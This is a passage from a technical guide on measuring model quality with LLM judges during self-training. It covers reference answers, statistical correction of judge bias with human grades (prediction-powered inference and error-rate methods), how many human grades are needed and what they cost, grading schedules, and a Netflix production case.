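Even the weakest of these judges, when given expert answers, did better than GPT-4o without them. The results apply to questions with agreed answers, because Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of cases on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

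The references have to be correct. Of the 40 answers GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. A slightly wrong reference can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, average agreement across the judges was 0.69 when they were given expert answers as references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had verified them, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references. Checking a model's answers is therefore a reasonable substitute for writing new ones.

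Writing and checking each finance question with its answer took about an hour. At that rate, 500 prompts would take about 500 hours, though a developer who already has the prompts should need less. The reference answers can be reused in every later round, but they should be written before round 1, because adding them later changes the judge's prompt and makes scores from before and after the change not comparable.

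Judges don't always follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to follow the reference when researchers replaced the correct one with a different answer. Real references are more plausible than these substitutes, and the large gains in the table suggest that judges usually follow correct ones. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, includes a simple check that developers could copy. Its judges also grade the reference solution itself, the solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives the reference solution a low mark, or either of the other two a high one, is not using the reference properly.

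Sometimes the judge lacks the source material, and a more capable judge won't help. In an example from Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), a model answered that its retrieved passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. In three attempts, a judge given only the answer found no fault with it. When also given the passages, the judge pointed out that one gave a price range. Across three judges, one of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, access to the source affected accuracy more than the choice of judge. On a test where guessing scores 0.5, accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it.

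The same preprint, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, reports that references helped on questions with a single answer but made the judge less precise on news summaries, where many versions are acceptable. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the gain in precision from the source article, so more of the judge's complaints were unfounded. Listing the requirements a response had to meet was more useful, and cut false complaints by 3.59 per faultless answer. Most of the numerical predictions Kumar and colleagues made in advance failed, so the direction of these effects is better supported than their size.

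A rubric is a more detailed list of this kind. It specifies what to look for, but the judge still needs the knowledge to recognise it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench verdicts that one judge had got wrong. Three language-model judges repeated its mistake 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. Several judges given the same rubric may therefore miss one another's mistakes.

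### Does the argument apply to values?

For a question about values, the standard is what people endorse, and there may be no fact that the model knows and the judge doesn't. Proposition 2 still applies because it needs only pass/fail grades from people and the judge. Dorner and colleagues include safety tests among the evaluations it covers. Proposition 1 carries over less well, because a model can become more capable without giving answers that people find more acceptable, and a more capable judge may not be closer to people's views.

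Graders can notice the same fault in an answer and disagree about how much it matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three language models graded a Thai bar exam answer that did not cite the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it 1.0 because of the omission. GPT-5.4 Pro noted the same omission but gave 5.5, close to the other two models' scores. The other two examiners gave 7.0 and 8.0. A stronger judge could not have settled this disagreement by reading the answer more carefully, because the examiners themselves differed on how much to penalize the omission.

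How easily a model outgrows its judge also depends on the judge's task. Deciding whether a response supports or opposes immigration, as in the study by Bhatia and colleagues, takes much less skill than writing the response. Deciding whether the response is fair is harder, because a skilled model could give both sides equal length but choose weak arguments for one of them, and a judge that doesn't know the stronger arguments would miss this. Responses about values also contain factual claims, which a weaker judge can get wrong just as it can on other topics.

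The evidence on judges that models have outgrown comes mostly from mathematics, finance and other subjects with right answers, so applying it to values is an inference. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) compared 11 models with human graders on 20 datasets and found that the models' reliability varied greatly with the property being judged and the graders' expertise, which is a reason for caution. For values, a list of agreed requirements is probably a safer aid than a single reference answer, since a judge might penalise acceptable responses for taking a different approach from the reference.

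### Accuracy or comparability

A developer whose model has outgrown the judge has to either keep a judge that makes more mistakes or switch judges and break the series of scores. Suppose a stronger judge becomes available in the ten-question example. It knows the answers to questions 1 to 9, and a round 3 model later answers all ten correctly.

| | Round 1 model | Round 2 model | Round 3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
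| Correct answers | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Old judge passes | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Stronger judge passes | 8 | 10 | 9 |

A developer who changes judges after round 1 without rescoring would see a rise from 9 to 10, half the real gain. If the stronger judge also grades the stored round 1 responses, the developer would see the correct rise, from 8 to 10. Rescoring earlier rounds should lose little accuracy, judging by the small changes that Singh and colleagues found when newly trained judges graded weaker models' responses.

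By round 3 the model is better than the stronger judge too, and its score falls even though it is now perfect. Replacing the judge helps only while a better one exists. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge no better than the model can at most halve the human grading needed.

Since the judge and the prompts stay fixed, a developer can find out before round 1 where the judge is likely to fail. The judge answers the prompts itself, without reference answers, and experts mark its answers once. The developer reports the model's scores separately for the questions the judge got right and those it got wrong. In the example, the model's score from the old judge stays at 6 out of 6 on the first group and falls from 3 to 1 out of 4 on the second. A fall only on the questions the judge got wrong is a reason to suspect the judge before the model. For value questions with no agreed answer, this check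 works only for the factual parts.

If the old and new judges disagree about the direction of change, people can check which is more accurate by grading only the responses on which the judges' verdicts differ. When the verdicts match, both judges are right or both are wrong, so those responses don't affect the comparison. In round 2 of the example, people would grade the answers to questions 7 to 9, and the stronger judge is right on all three. But both judges pass the model's wrong answer to question 10, and people will find that mistake only if they also grade some of the responses on which the judges agree.

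## How do fresh human grades correct the judge's scores?

If people grade a random sample of a round's responses, the average gap between the judge's grades and theirs estimates the judge's bias on the whole frozen set. The developer can subtract this estimate from the judge's overall average. The correction works for any pattern in the judge's mistakes, but the sample has to be random and come from the current round.

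### Subtracting the judge's bias

For pass/fail grades, the formula is

corrected pass rate = judge's rate on all responses − (judge's rate on the gold subset − people's rate on the gold subset)

In round 2 of the example with 500 prompts, the judge passes 81% of the responses. Suppose people grade a random 150 of them and pass 108 (72%), while the judge passes 119 of the same 150 (79.3%). The judge's pass rate on this sample is about 7 points higher than people's, so the corrected pass rate is 81 − 7 = 74%, an estimate of the share people would pass if they graded all 500.

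The formula can also start from the human grades:

corrected pass rate = people's rate on the gold subset + (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the gold subset)

The judge passed a slightly smaller share of responses in the sample than in the full set, which suggests the sample was a little worse than average. The second term corrects for this by adding about 2 points to the 72%.

The correction requires no assumptions about the judge. Each response has a gap of +1 if the judge wrongly passes it, −1 if the judge wrongly fails it, and 0 if the judge and people agree. The judge bias is the average gap across the full set. If every response is equally likely to be selected for human grading, the average gap in the selected subset will equal the judge bias on average over many possible draws.

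Survey statisticians have long used this method when they had a prediction for everyone but the true answer for only a few. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces it to Cassel and colleagues (1976). Machine learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference, or PPI, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which extended the idea to many other statistics. That paper also covers a fixed list of items with a random graded subset, which fits a frozen set.

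### How much error remains

The result still depends on which 150 responses people happened to grade. In the full set, the judge passes 352 of the 370 good responses (95%) and 53 of the 130 bad ones. The gap is therefore +1 for 53 responses, −1 for 18 and 0 for the other 429, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The 95% margin, which covers the error in about 95% of possible draws, is

1.96 × √(1 − 150/500) × 0.37 / √150 = 0.050, or 5.0 points

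The first square root is the finite-population correction, which *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes for samples drawn without replacement. It shrinks to zero as the subset grows to include everything, because nothing is then left to estimate. Human grades alone have a standard deviation of 0.44, which gives a margin of 5.9 points. Adding the judge's grades reduces the margin by about 0.9 points.

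These margins apply only to the 500 prompts in the set. For a claim about other prompts of the same kind, the margins would widen to about 6.3 points with the judge and 7.0 without it. The narrower margins are right for tracking a model on a frozen set, although a change between two rounds includes the error of both estimates.

### Giving a poor judge less weight

A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If a judge passed 81% of responses at random, subtracting its bias would give a margin of 7.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the human grades alone. The tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

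corrected pass rate = people's rate on the gold subset + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the gold subset)

Setting the weight λ to 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

The best weight is the covariance of the judge's and people's grades divided by the variance of the judge's grades. With pass/fail grades, this is the share of good responses among those the judge passes minus the share among those it fails. In round 2, people would pass 352 of the 405 responses the judge passes (87%) and 18 of the 95 it fails (19%), so the best weight is 0.68. The estimate becomes 72 + 0.68 × 1.7, or about 73%, with a margin of 4.7 points. For a judge that grades at random, the two shares are equal, the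 weight is 0, and the margin is 5.9 points.

Dorner and colleagues show that with the best weight, the variance is never higher than with human grades alone. But the developer has to estimate the weight from the graded responses, which adds some error when there are few of them.

With a set as small as 500, it matters which responses the judge's average covers. Dorner and colleagues describe a version that averages only the responses people did not grade, here 350. Without tuning, that version has a margin of 6.1 points in the example, which is worse than ignoring the judge. With tuning, both versions give the same estimate, though theirs uses a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.68.

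### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Another correction comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of good responses it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad responses it fails. These are the p and q in the earlier formula for judge bias. If people would pass a share b of the responses, the judge's pass rate J is

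J = p × b + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (J + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

In round 2, the sensitivity is 0.95 and the specificity about 0.59, so b = 0.40 / 0.54, or 74%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. In the paper's simulations, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, with 200 human grades and 1,000 judged responses. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. An interval based on the judge's raw scores almost never did, except at a few levels of accuracy where the judge's mistakes cancelled out.

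The method could save a lot of human work in self-training. If the judge's error rates never changed, people could measure them once, in round 1, and the developer could reuse them in every later round.

### Why an old calibration fails

In the example, the error rates do change. The judge's specificity was 0.70 in round 1, when it passed 30 of 100 bad responses. Using the round 1 rates in round 2 gives

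b = (0.81 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.51 / 0.65 = 78.5%

The true figure is 74%. The developer would see a fall of 1.5 points from round 1 instead of the actual 6. Subtracting the round 1 bias of 2 points would not correct the error, since it gives 79%.

When both rounds use the same error rates, the corrected change is the change in the judge's pass rate divided by p + q − 1. The judge's pass rate fell by 1 point, so the corrected fall is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5 points. Reusing an old calibration therefore magnifies any change in the pass rate, including one caused by a change in the judge's bias. In round 2, the judge's acceptance rate for bad responses rises by 11 percentage points. Bad responses are 26% of the set, so this adds 2.9 points to the pass rate, which becomes an error of 4.5 points after dividing by 0.65.

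Fiedler proves that any method that shares one calibration between models has to divide the judge's gap by p + q − 1. This division explains why the reused correction made the biology result described earlier worse. The judge's p + q − 1 on Qwen's responses was 0.528, and dividing the judge's 11.5-point gap by 0.528 gives 21.8 points.

Checking whether the error rates have changed is sensible but may not be enough. In mathematics, the difference in p + q − 1 between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, yet the reused calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.6, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. The check also requires human grades for the new model's responses, which a developer can use for a fresh correction.

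### What "distribution shift" covers

Lee and colleagues write that their estimate stays unbiased under distribution shift. Their claim does not contradict the results above, because they use the term only for a change in the share of good responses between the graded set and the new one. The judge's error rates on good and bad responses must stay the same.

The method does have an advantage for that kind of change. If the judge had kept its round 1 error rates in round 2, it would have passed 78.1% of the responses. The formula with the old rates would then give the correct 74%, while subtracting the old bias of 2 points would give 76.1%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where the true accuracy was 50% and the accuracy in the graded set ranged from 25% to 75%. They kept the error rates equal in both sets, so the simulation does not test what happens when training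 changes the judge's error rates.

They acknowledge that length and style may also affect a judge, and suggest measuring error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's scores, and combining the results. This could help in the earlier example, where bad responses with a confident tone became more common each round. The method works only if the developer knows which feature matters and can identify it in the responses, and if the error rates within each group stay the same.

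The developer doesn't need this kind of robustness when humans grade a fresh random subset of the judged responses. The share of good responses in that subset differs from the share in the full set only by chance.

### The same human grades under each method

Fiedler also shows that the error-rate correction is the tuned formula with λ set to 1 / (p + q − 1). We can therefore compare all the methods by how much weight each puts on the judge's scores. The table uses the 150 human grades from the example, except in the last row.

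| Method | Weight | Estimate | Margin, in points | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 0 | 72% | 5.9 | Random subset |
| Tuned PPI | 0.68 | 73% | 4.7 | Random subset, enough grades to estimate the weight |
| PPI without tuning | 1 | 74% | 5.0 | Random subset |
| Error rates from round 2 | 1.84 | 75% | 7.7 | Representative error rates |
| Error rates from round 1 | 1.54 | 78.5% | Does not cover the 4.5-point bias | Error rates have not changed |

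The estimates differ partly by chance, so the margins are a better guide. With fresh grades, using the judge's error rates to correct its scores works worse here than ignoring the judge, because the judge accepts too many bad responses. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be to avoid this. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses and grades a very large set must be right about 88% of the time when people would pass 74% of the responses.

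Other comparisons also favour PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that PPI had less bias in small samples and more efficient intervals than the error-rate correction. Another method in the paper did better than untuned PPI, but Fiedler notes that for pass/fail grades it is equivalent to tuned PPI in large samples.

Fresh human grades do not always correct a very poor judge's scores. When Fiedler used about 240 graded biology questions for each model, the error-rate correction put Gemma 3 behind by 6.6 points, with an interval from −64 to +35, too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13.3 points, and its interval of 8.2 to 18.5 excludes the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky set of graded questions may explain the error.

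In a small simulated study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how well the correction can work when style changes. It compares two versions of a system that writes feedback on practice job interviews. The new version was better by about 1.5 points out of 25 but wrote shorter text, and the judge favored longer text. Across 60 interviews, the new version's raw judge scores were 0.08 points lower than the old version's. With 15 human grades per version, PPI estimated that the new version was 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's scores agreed closely with the human grades, so a developer who checked only agreement would have missed the improvement.

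Fifteen is also the lowest number of human grades that Arawjo's software accepts, because PPI can do worse than human grades alone when there are very few of them. Arawjo recommends at least 30. If people and the judge agree on all 30 responses, the formula treats the judge as perfect, but a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would agree on all 30 in about one sample in five. To guard against this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the graded set, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

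A large pool of judged responses also makes the corrected estimate more precise. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a test on product searches in which 30 human-graded queries gave a standard error of 4.45. Adding a judge's grades for 60,000 queries cut it to 3.50, and adding grades for 3,000 queries cut it nearly as much. Both pools are much larger than a typical frozen set, so a developer with 500 prompts should expect a smaller reduction.

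*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) trades a little bias for less random error. It estimates the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that the human grades make plausible. Compared with methods such as tuned PPI, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% (about 5% in typical error). Making separate estimates for responses on which the judge was more and less confident lowered it by up to about 30% (about 16% in typical error). The gains were largest when human grades were scarce. The range has to come from current grades. Shen and colleagues prove that fixing the error rates at wrong values leaves a bias that more grading cannot remove, which could happen if a developer reused the error rates from round 1.

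### Why the subset must be random

Developers may want people to grade the responses that look most suspicious. This helps find the judge's mistakes, but it is a bad way to measure their average. Suppose a developer worries that the judge is too lenient and has people grade only the responses it passed. People would fail about 13% of these, so the gap would look like 13 points and the corrected pass rate would be 68%. That estimate is 6 points too low because nobody graded the good responses that the judge failed.

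Responses can have unequal chances of being selected for human grading, as long as the developer knows those chances and weights the grades to match. Suppose people grade a random 100 of the judge's 405 passes and a random 50 of its 95 fails. They would typically find 13 bad responses among the passes and 9 or 10 good ones among the fails. Each graded pass represents 4.05 responses and each graded fail represents 1.9. With those weights, the average gap is 7 points and the corrected rate is 74%. Without them, the gap is about 2.4 points and the corrected rate is 78.6%.

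Weighting cannot correct for responses that had no chance of being selected for human grading. One strategy in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) is to have people label the texts on which the model is least confident. If people grade only those, they could miss any number of confident mistakes in the rest of the set. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses a safer design to study different groups' opinions. It assigns more human grading to the groups where the model's predicted error is highest, but gives every case some chance of selection and weights each grade by the inverse of that chance.

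A simpler option is for people to grade the same share of the judge's passes and fails, such as 30% of each. In the example, the ordinary average of the human grades then has a margin of about 4.7 points, the same as tuned PPI, and needs no correction formula. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the scores, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worth the effort. For self-training, the drawback is that the judge's passes and fails change each round, so people would no longer grade the same prompts every time.

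A random subset can also become unrepresentative after the draw. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt to fix disagreements on the gold subset, the judge will probably do better there than on the other prompts, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo therefore advises tuning the judge on separate data. The same problem arises if developers train the model on the graded responses or choose a checkpoint by its human grades, because the model may then improve more on the gold subset than on the rest of the frozen set.

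## How much human grading is needed, and how often?

Measuring one round's pass rate to within 5 percentage points on a frozen set of 500 prompts requires people to grade roughly 135 to 190 of the responses. The lower figure assumes a judge model grades all 500 and predicts people's grades moderately well. Confirming a change of a few points between rounds usually takes more grades, and measuring rare failures can take thousands.

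### A formula for the number of grades

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to plan the number of human grades in advance. The calculation starts from n*, the number of human grades that would give the desired precision without a judge. The judge then grades N responses, and people grade a random n of them. The squared correlation, R², is the share of the variation in human grades that the judge's grades predict. Kim's equation for the variance of the corrected average rearranges to

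n = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n* − R²)

Suppose 200 human grades would be enough without a judge, and R² is 0.70. If the judge grades 2,000 responses, people need to grade about 65. If people grade 100, it is enough for the judge to grade 400.

More judge grades can't eliminate the need for human grades, because they reduce the error from having a limited number of responses but not the error from the part of people's grades that the judge fails to predict. As N grows, n approaches a floor of n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in this example, so millions of extra judge grades would reduce the human grades needed by only five more. With a weak judge, extra judge grades make almost no difference. If n* is 100 and R² is 0.1, doubling N from 200 to 400 lowers the human grades needed from 95 to 92. If R² is 0.8, the same doubling lowers them from 33 to 25.

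Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this floor into a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R². In their blood pressure data, a model with an R² of 0.26 cut the required measurements by 24%, from 187 to 142. The rule assumes far more predictions than human labels. When they compared two types of pancreatic cell with only 500 predictions, an R² of 0.97 cut the required labels by 59%, from 785 to 325. The formulas are least reliable below about 25 human labels.

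People can grade slightly fewer responses if they grade a larger share of those on which the judge is less reliable. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 responses, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3. The plan that needs the fewest human grades takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Kim compares this with a plan that takes 195, but most of those grades come from the group where the judge is already reliable. Grading the same share of both groups would take about 102 by the same equation, so the realistic saving is about 8%. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, for groups with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1.

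### What R² to expect

An R² of 0.70 is optimistic for open-ended work. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models with teaching assistants who had marked 56 student projects. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.74, which gives R² values from 0.21 to 0.55. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation, although its marks averaged 41 points lower than the assistants' on a 100-point scale. The correction removes a steady bias like this, so it does not make a judge less useful. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human scores, which suggests an R² of about 0.3.

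Developers usually estimate R² from a small pilot, and Kim warns that overestimating it leads to collecting too few human grades. A developer who plans for an R² of 0.70 and wants the precision of 200 human grades without a judge would collect 65. If the true R² is 0.37, those 65 grades give only the precision of 101 without a judge. Kim suggests planning with a low value or checking a range of values.

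In self-training, R² can also change between rounds. In the example with 500 prompts, it falls from 0.46 in round 1 to 0.37 in round 2 because the judge accepts a larger share of the bad responses.

### When a judge can save at most half

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human grades any judge can save when grades are pass/fail and people grade a random sample. Their Theorem 5 shows that no unbiased method can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than a factor of 1 / (1 − R²). Theorem 6 shows that R² is at most 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the rate at which people pass the model's responses. Under that condition, a judge cannot cut the required human grades by more than half, however many responses it grades.

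A judge that meets the condition agrees with people no more often than a grader that passes every response, because that grader would agree with people exactly as often as people pass responses. On questions with two possible answers, such a judge is also no more accurate than the model it grades, which is likely once self-training has improved the model enough.

High agreement between the judge and people doesn't guarantee that people can grade less. If people would pass 95% of responses and the judge passed a random 95%, the two would agree on about 90% of them and the judge would have no bias. But its grades would contain no information about which responses were good, so people would have to grade as many as before.

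In practice, the saving is often smaller than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. On both tests, it stayed below half except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. This was true even for some judges stronger than the model they graded. Using the probability the judge assigned to an answer, instead of a yes/no verdict, helped a little.

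A judge can replace more expert grades when judging is much easier than answering, as may be the case when classifying whether a response supports or opposes immigration. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of expert grades needed by at most a factor of four, instead of two. The theorem also applies to crowdworkers. If their majority vote is less accurate than the model, their grades can at most halve the number of expert grades needed.

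### Grades for the 500-prompt example

In round 2 of the example, the judge agrees with people on 85.8% of responses and people would pass 74%, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply. The saving is still well below half. People and the judge both pass 70.4% of the responses, which gives

R² = (0.704 − 0.81 × 0.74)² / (0.81 × 0.19 × 0.74 × 0.26) = 0.37

The table shows how many responses people have to grade to reach a given 95% margin. The "with the judge" column uses the tuned correction described earlier and assumes the developer already knows the best weight.

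| Aim | Human grades alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points on these 500 prompts | 186 | 136 |
| Within 3 points on these 500 prompts | 311 | 255 |
| Within 5 points on other prompts of the same kind | 296 | 239 |

For a 5-point margin on these prompts, using the judge saves 50 human grades, or 27%. The saving is smaller than the rule of thumb's 37% because the prompt set is small and people grade a large part of it, so human grades alone leave less uncertainty than the rule assumes.

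The saving in human grading can shrink as the model improves. In the earlier case, the pass rate rises to 90% but the judge rejects 12% of the good responses because they are unfamiliar. Agreement is then 86%, below the pass rate, so the limit applies. R² is only 0.21, and the saving is below even that limit.

### Comparing two rounds

A change between two rounds is harder to measure than either pass rate because both estimates contain error. If people grade separate random samples in each round, and each estimate has a margin of error of 5 points, the margin on the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. An estimated fall of 6 points would have an interval from −13 to +1, so the developer couldn't rule out that the model hadn't changed. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point fall, the developer would need a margin of about 3 points in each round. That takes about 311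 human grades per round, or 255 with the judge.

Grading the same prompts in both rounds can require far fewer human grades, because it removes the differences that arise when some prompts are harder than others for every version of the model. Suppose that, across the 500 prompts, 50 responses went from good to bad between the rounds and 20 went from bad to good, a net fall of 30, or 6 points. With 150 human grades per round and no judge, the margins would be as follows.

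| Prompts that people grade | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| A new random 150 in each round | 7.9 points |
| The same random 150 in both rounds | 4.9 points |

On average, the second plan is just enough to establish the fall. With separate samples, the same precision would take about 263 grades per round.

The gain depends on how many results change. If 100 responses had become worse and 70 better, the net fall would still be 6 points, but the margin for the same 150 prompts would be 7.8 points, almost as large as for separate samples. When a model samples its responses, some results will change by chance, which reduces the gain.

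A judge can also improve a paired comparison. Chen and colleagues show that the improvement depends on how well changes in the judge's grades predict changes in people's grades. The R² for these changes can be much higher or lower than the judge's R² within a round. If the judge's changes predicted 20% of the variation in people's changes, the margin of error in the example would fall from 4.9 to 4.4 points.

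### Rare failures

A sample of 150 is too small to reliably detect failures that occur in about 1% of responses. If 5 of the 500 responses contain a serious failure, a random sample of 150 will miss all five about one time in six. Finding no failures in 150 responses only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 2%. To show that it is below 1%, graders would have to find no failures in 299 responses. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would require about 2,300 grades in each round.

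The judge's grades reduce these numbers very little. Chen and colleagues planned a study of melanoma, which appeared in 1.8% of skin images. Their best model ranked an image with melanoma above one without it 83% of the time, but 10,000 of its predictions cut the required labels only from 1,334 to 1,296, because R² was below 0.05.

People can instead grade every response that the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 20 of the 500 responses, and people grade all 20 and a random 130 of the other 480. They now know how many of the flagged responses are real failures. But if they find no failures among the 130, as many as nine of the ungraded responses could still be failures.

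### From grades to hours

If two people grade each response and each grade takes five minutes, grading 150 responses takes 25 hours per round. Achieving a 5-point margin takes 31 hours with human grades alone and about 23 with the judge, so using the judge saves roughly one working day. The five-minute figure is an assumption, but it is plausible for a 4,000-character response, which takes about three minutes to read.

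Documented grading times vary far more than the savings from any formula do. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each spent about six hours checking model answers against known correct answers. They gave a total of 10,800 labels, each taking about six seconds. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people needed one to two hours to decide whether "they" was singular or plural in 100 short texts. Validators took four minutes per question for *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions. For *ORCA* (2026), experts needed 15 minutes to verify a short piece of translated code and an hour for a whole project. For *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional work, each expert comparison took over an hour.

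| Work | Time per grade | 150 responses with two graders |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked against a reference (*Flaw or Artifact?*) | 6 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Short texts (*Who is the Pronoun Pro?*) | 36 to 72 seconds | 3 to 6 hours |
| Expert-level questions (*MRMR*) | 4 minutes | 20 hours |
| Assumption used here | 5 minutes | 25 hours |
| Short pieces of code (*ORCA*) | 15 minutes | 75 hours |
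| Professional work (*GDPval*) | Over an hour | Over 300 hours |

Pay varies too. Labelling 5,000 short comments for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cost $416, or about 8 cents each, at £9 an hour. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), labels from three crowdworkers cost £0.41 per text. The advertised price can understate the cost of usable labels. The crowdworkers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* cost $40.98 per 100 texts, but $93.33 per 100 usable ones after the researchers discarded unreliable workers' labels.

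Expert grades cost much more. *MRMR* paid $7 an hour and *ORCA* $24, so 25 hours of grading would cost $175 or $600 at those rates. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had clinicians grade answers to questions from Rwandan health workers on 11 criteria. Human grading cost $9.17 per answer, which would come to about $1,400 for 150 responses, while the most expensive judge cost about $0.12 per answer. But the best judge's scores were equivalent to the clinicians' on only four of the 11 criteria, so it was not a substitute for them.

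Evaluations also differ in how many people grade each response. Two people reviewed each case in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), while *Flaw or Artifact?* used a majority vote of three. If the graders apply the same standard, grading more responses once gives a more precise average than grading fewer responses twice. But measuring how far graders disagree requires having more than one person grade some of the responses. A reasonable compromise is to grade 200 responses and have a second person grade 50 of them. In the example, this would take about 21 hours and have a margin of 4.7 points from human grades alone. Grading 150 responses twice would take 25 hours and have a margin of 5.9 points.

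### Every round, every few rounds, or on a trigger

The table compares human grading schedules for a programme of 12 rounds, with two graders and five minutes per grade. The margins are for one round's pass rate and are calculated from both the human and the judge's grades, using the figures from round 2.

| Schedule | Hours in total | Margin in each graded round | Longest wait before people grade a changed model |
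|---|---|---|---|
| 150 responses every round | 300 | 4.7 points | None |
| 150 responses in rounds 1, 4, 7 and 10 | 100 | 4.7 points | Two rounds |
| 50 responses every round | 100 | 9.2 points | None |
| 150 responses in round 1 and after each trigger | 25, plus 25 per trigger | 4.7 points | Until something sets off a trigger |

In the second schedule, nobody grades rounds 11 and 12, so a developer who plans to release the final model should add a check at the end.

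Grading every round makes the most sense when each round's result decides whether training continues. Small samples every round can reveal a sudden collapse but not a 5-point decline. Larger samples every few rounds measure quality more precisely, but training may continue for two more rounds after the model has become worse. Storing every response makes waiting less harmful, because graders who find a problem in round 7 can go back and grade rounds 5 and 6 to find out when it began.

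Several events are good reasons to add human grades outside the schedule:

- A new judge, prompt or parser. Double scoring measures the shift, but people have to settle which judge is closer to the human standard.
- A new source of training data. It may change the judge's error rates, especially if the judge or a related model wrote the data.
- A surprising score. The developer should decide beforehand what counts as surprising, such as a change of more than 5 points, or every unwelcome result will look like a reason to check and every welcome one will not.

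All of these checks need human grades from round 1 for comparison.

### Weekly grading at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that combines regular human grading with a trigger. At Netflix, a language model wrote short explanations of why a title was being recommended, and judges decided which ones to show. The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people graded about 300 of each week's explanations, with at least three graders for each one.

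The sample had fixed shares of explanations that the judges had accepted at once, accepted after revision, or rejected. It also included extra explanations for new titles, where Netflix expected the judges to perform worst. The graders' majority verdict served as the standard. An alert went off if a judge's agreement with this standard fell more than two standard deviations below the individual graders' average.

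No alert sounded during a five-week test with tens of millions of members, which is encouraging, but the alert could miss a substantial change. Suppose three graders caught 80%, 85% and 95% of the bad explanations. Their average is 86.7% and the standard deviation is 7.6 points, so the limit is about 71%. A judge that used to catch 85% could fall to 72% without an alert. Kong and colleagues chose a flexible limit so that the system wouldn't penalise a judge for cases people also found hard, but a standard deviation based on only three graders is very uncertain.

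The graders still found problems that the agreement figures did not show. Some explanations compared stand-up comedy specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others passed every criterion but were confusing to read. Netflix's writing experts revised the grading guidelines when such patterns recurred. A developer who collects only pass/fail grades would miss these patterns, so it is worth asking graders to write down their reasons.

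The Netflix system differs from self-training because it was meant mainly to handle a changing catalogue, not a model trained on its own output. An alert also leads to changes in the judge's instructions, and in self-training such changes would mean rescoring the earlier rounds. No alert sounded, so this part of the system was not tested in live use.

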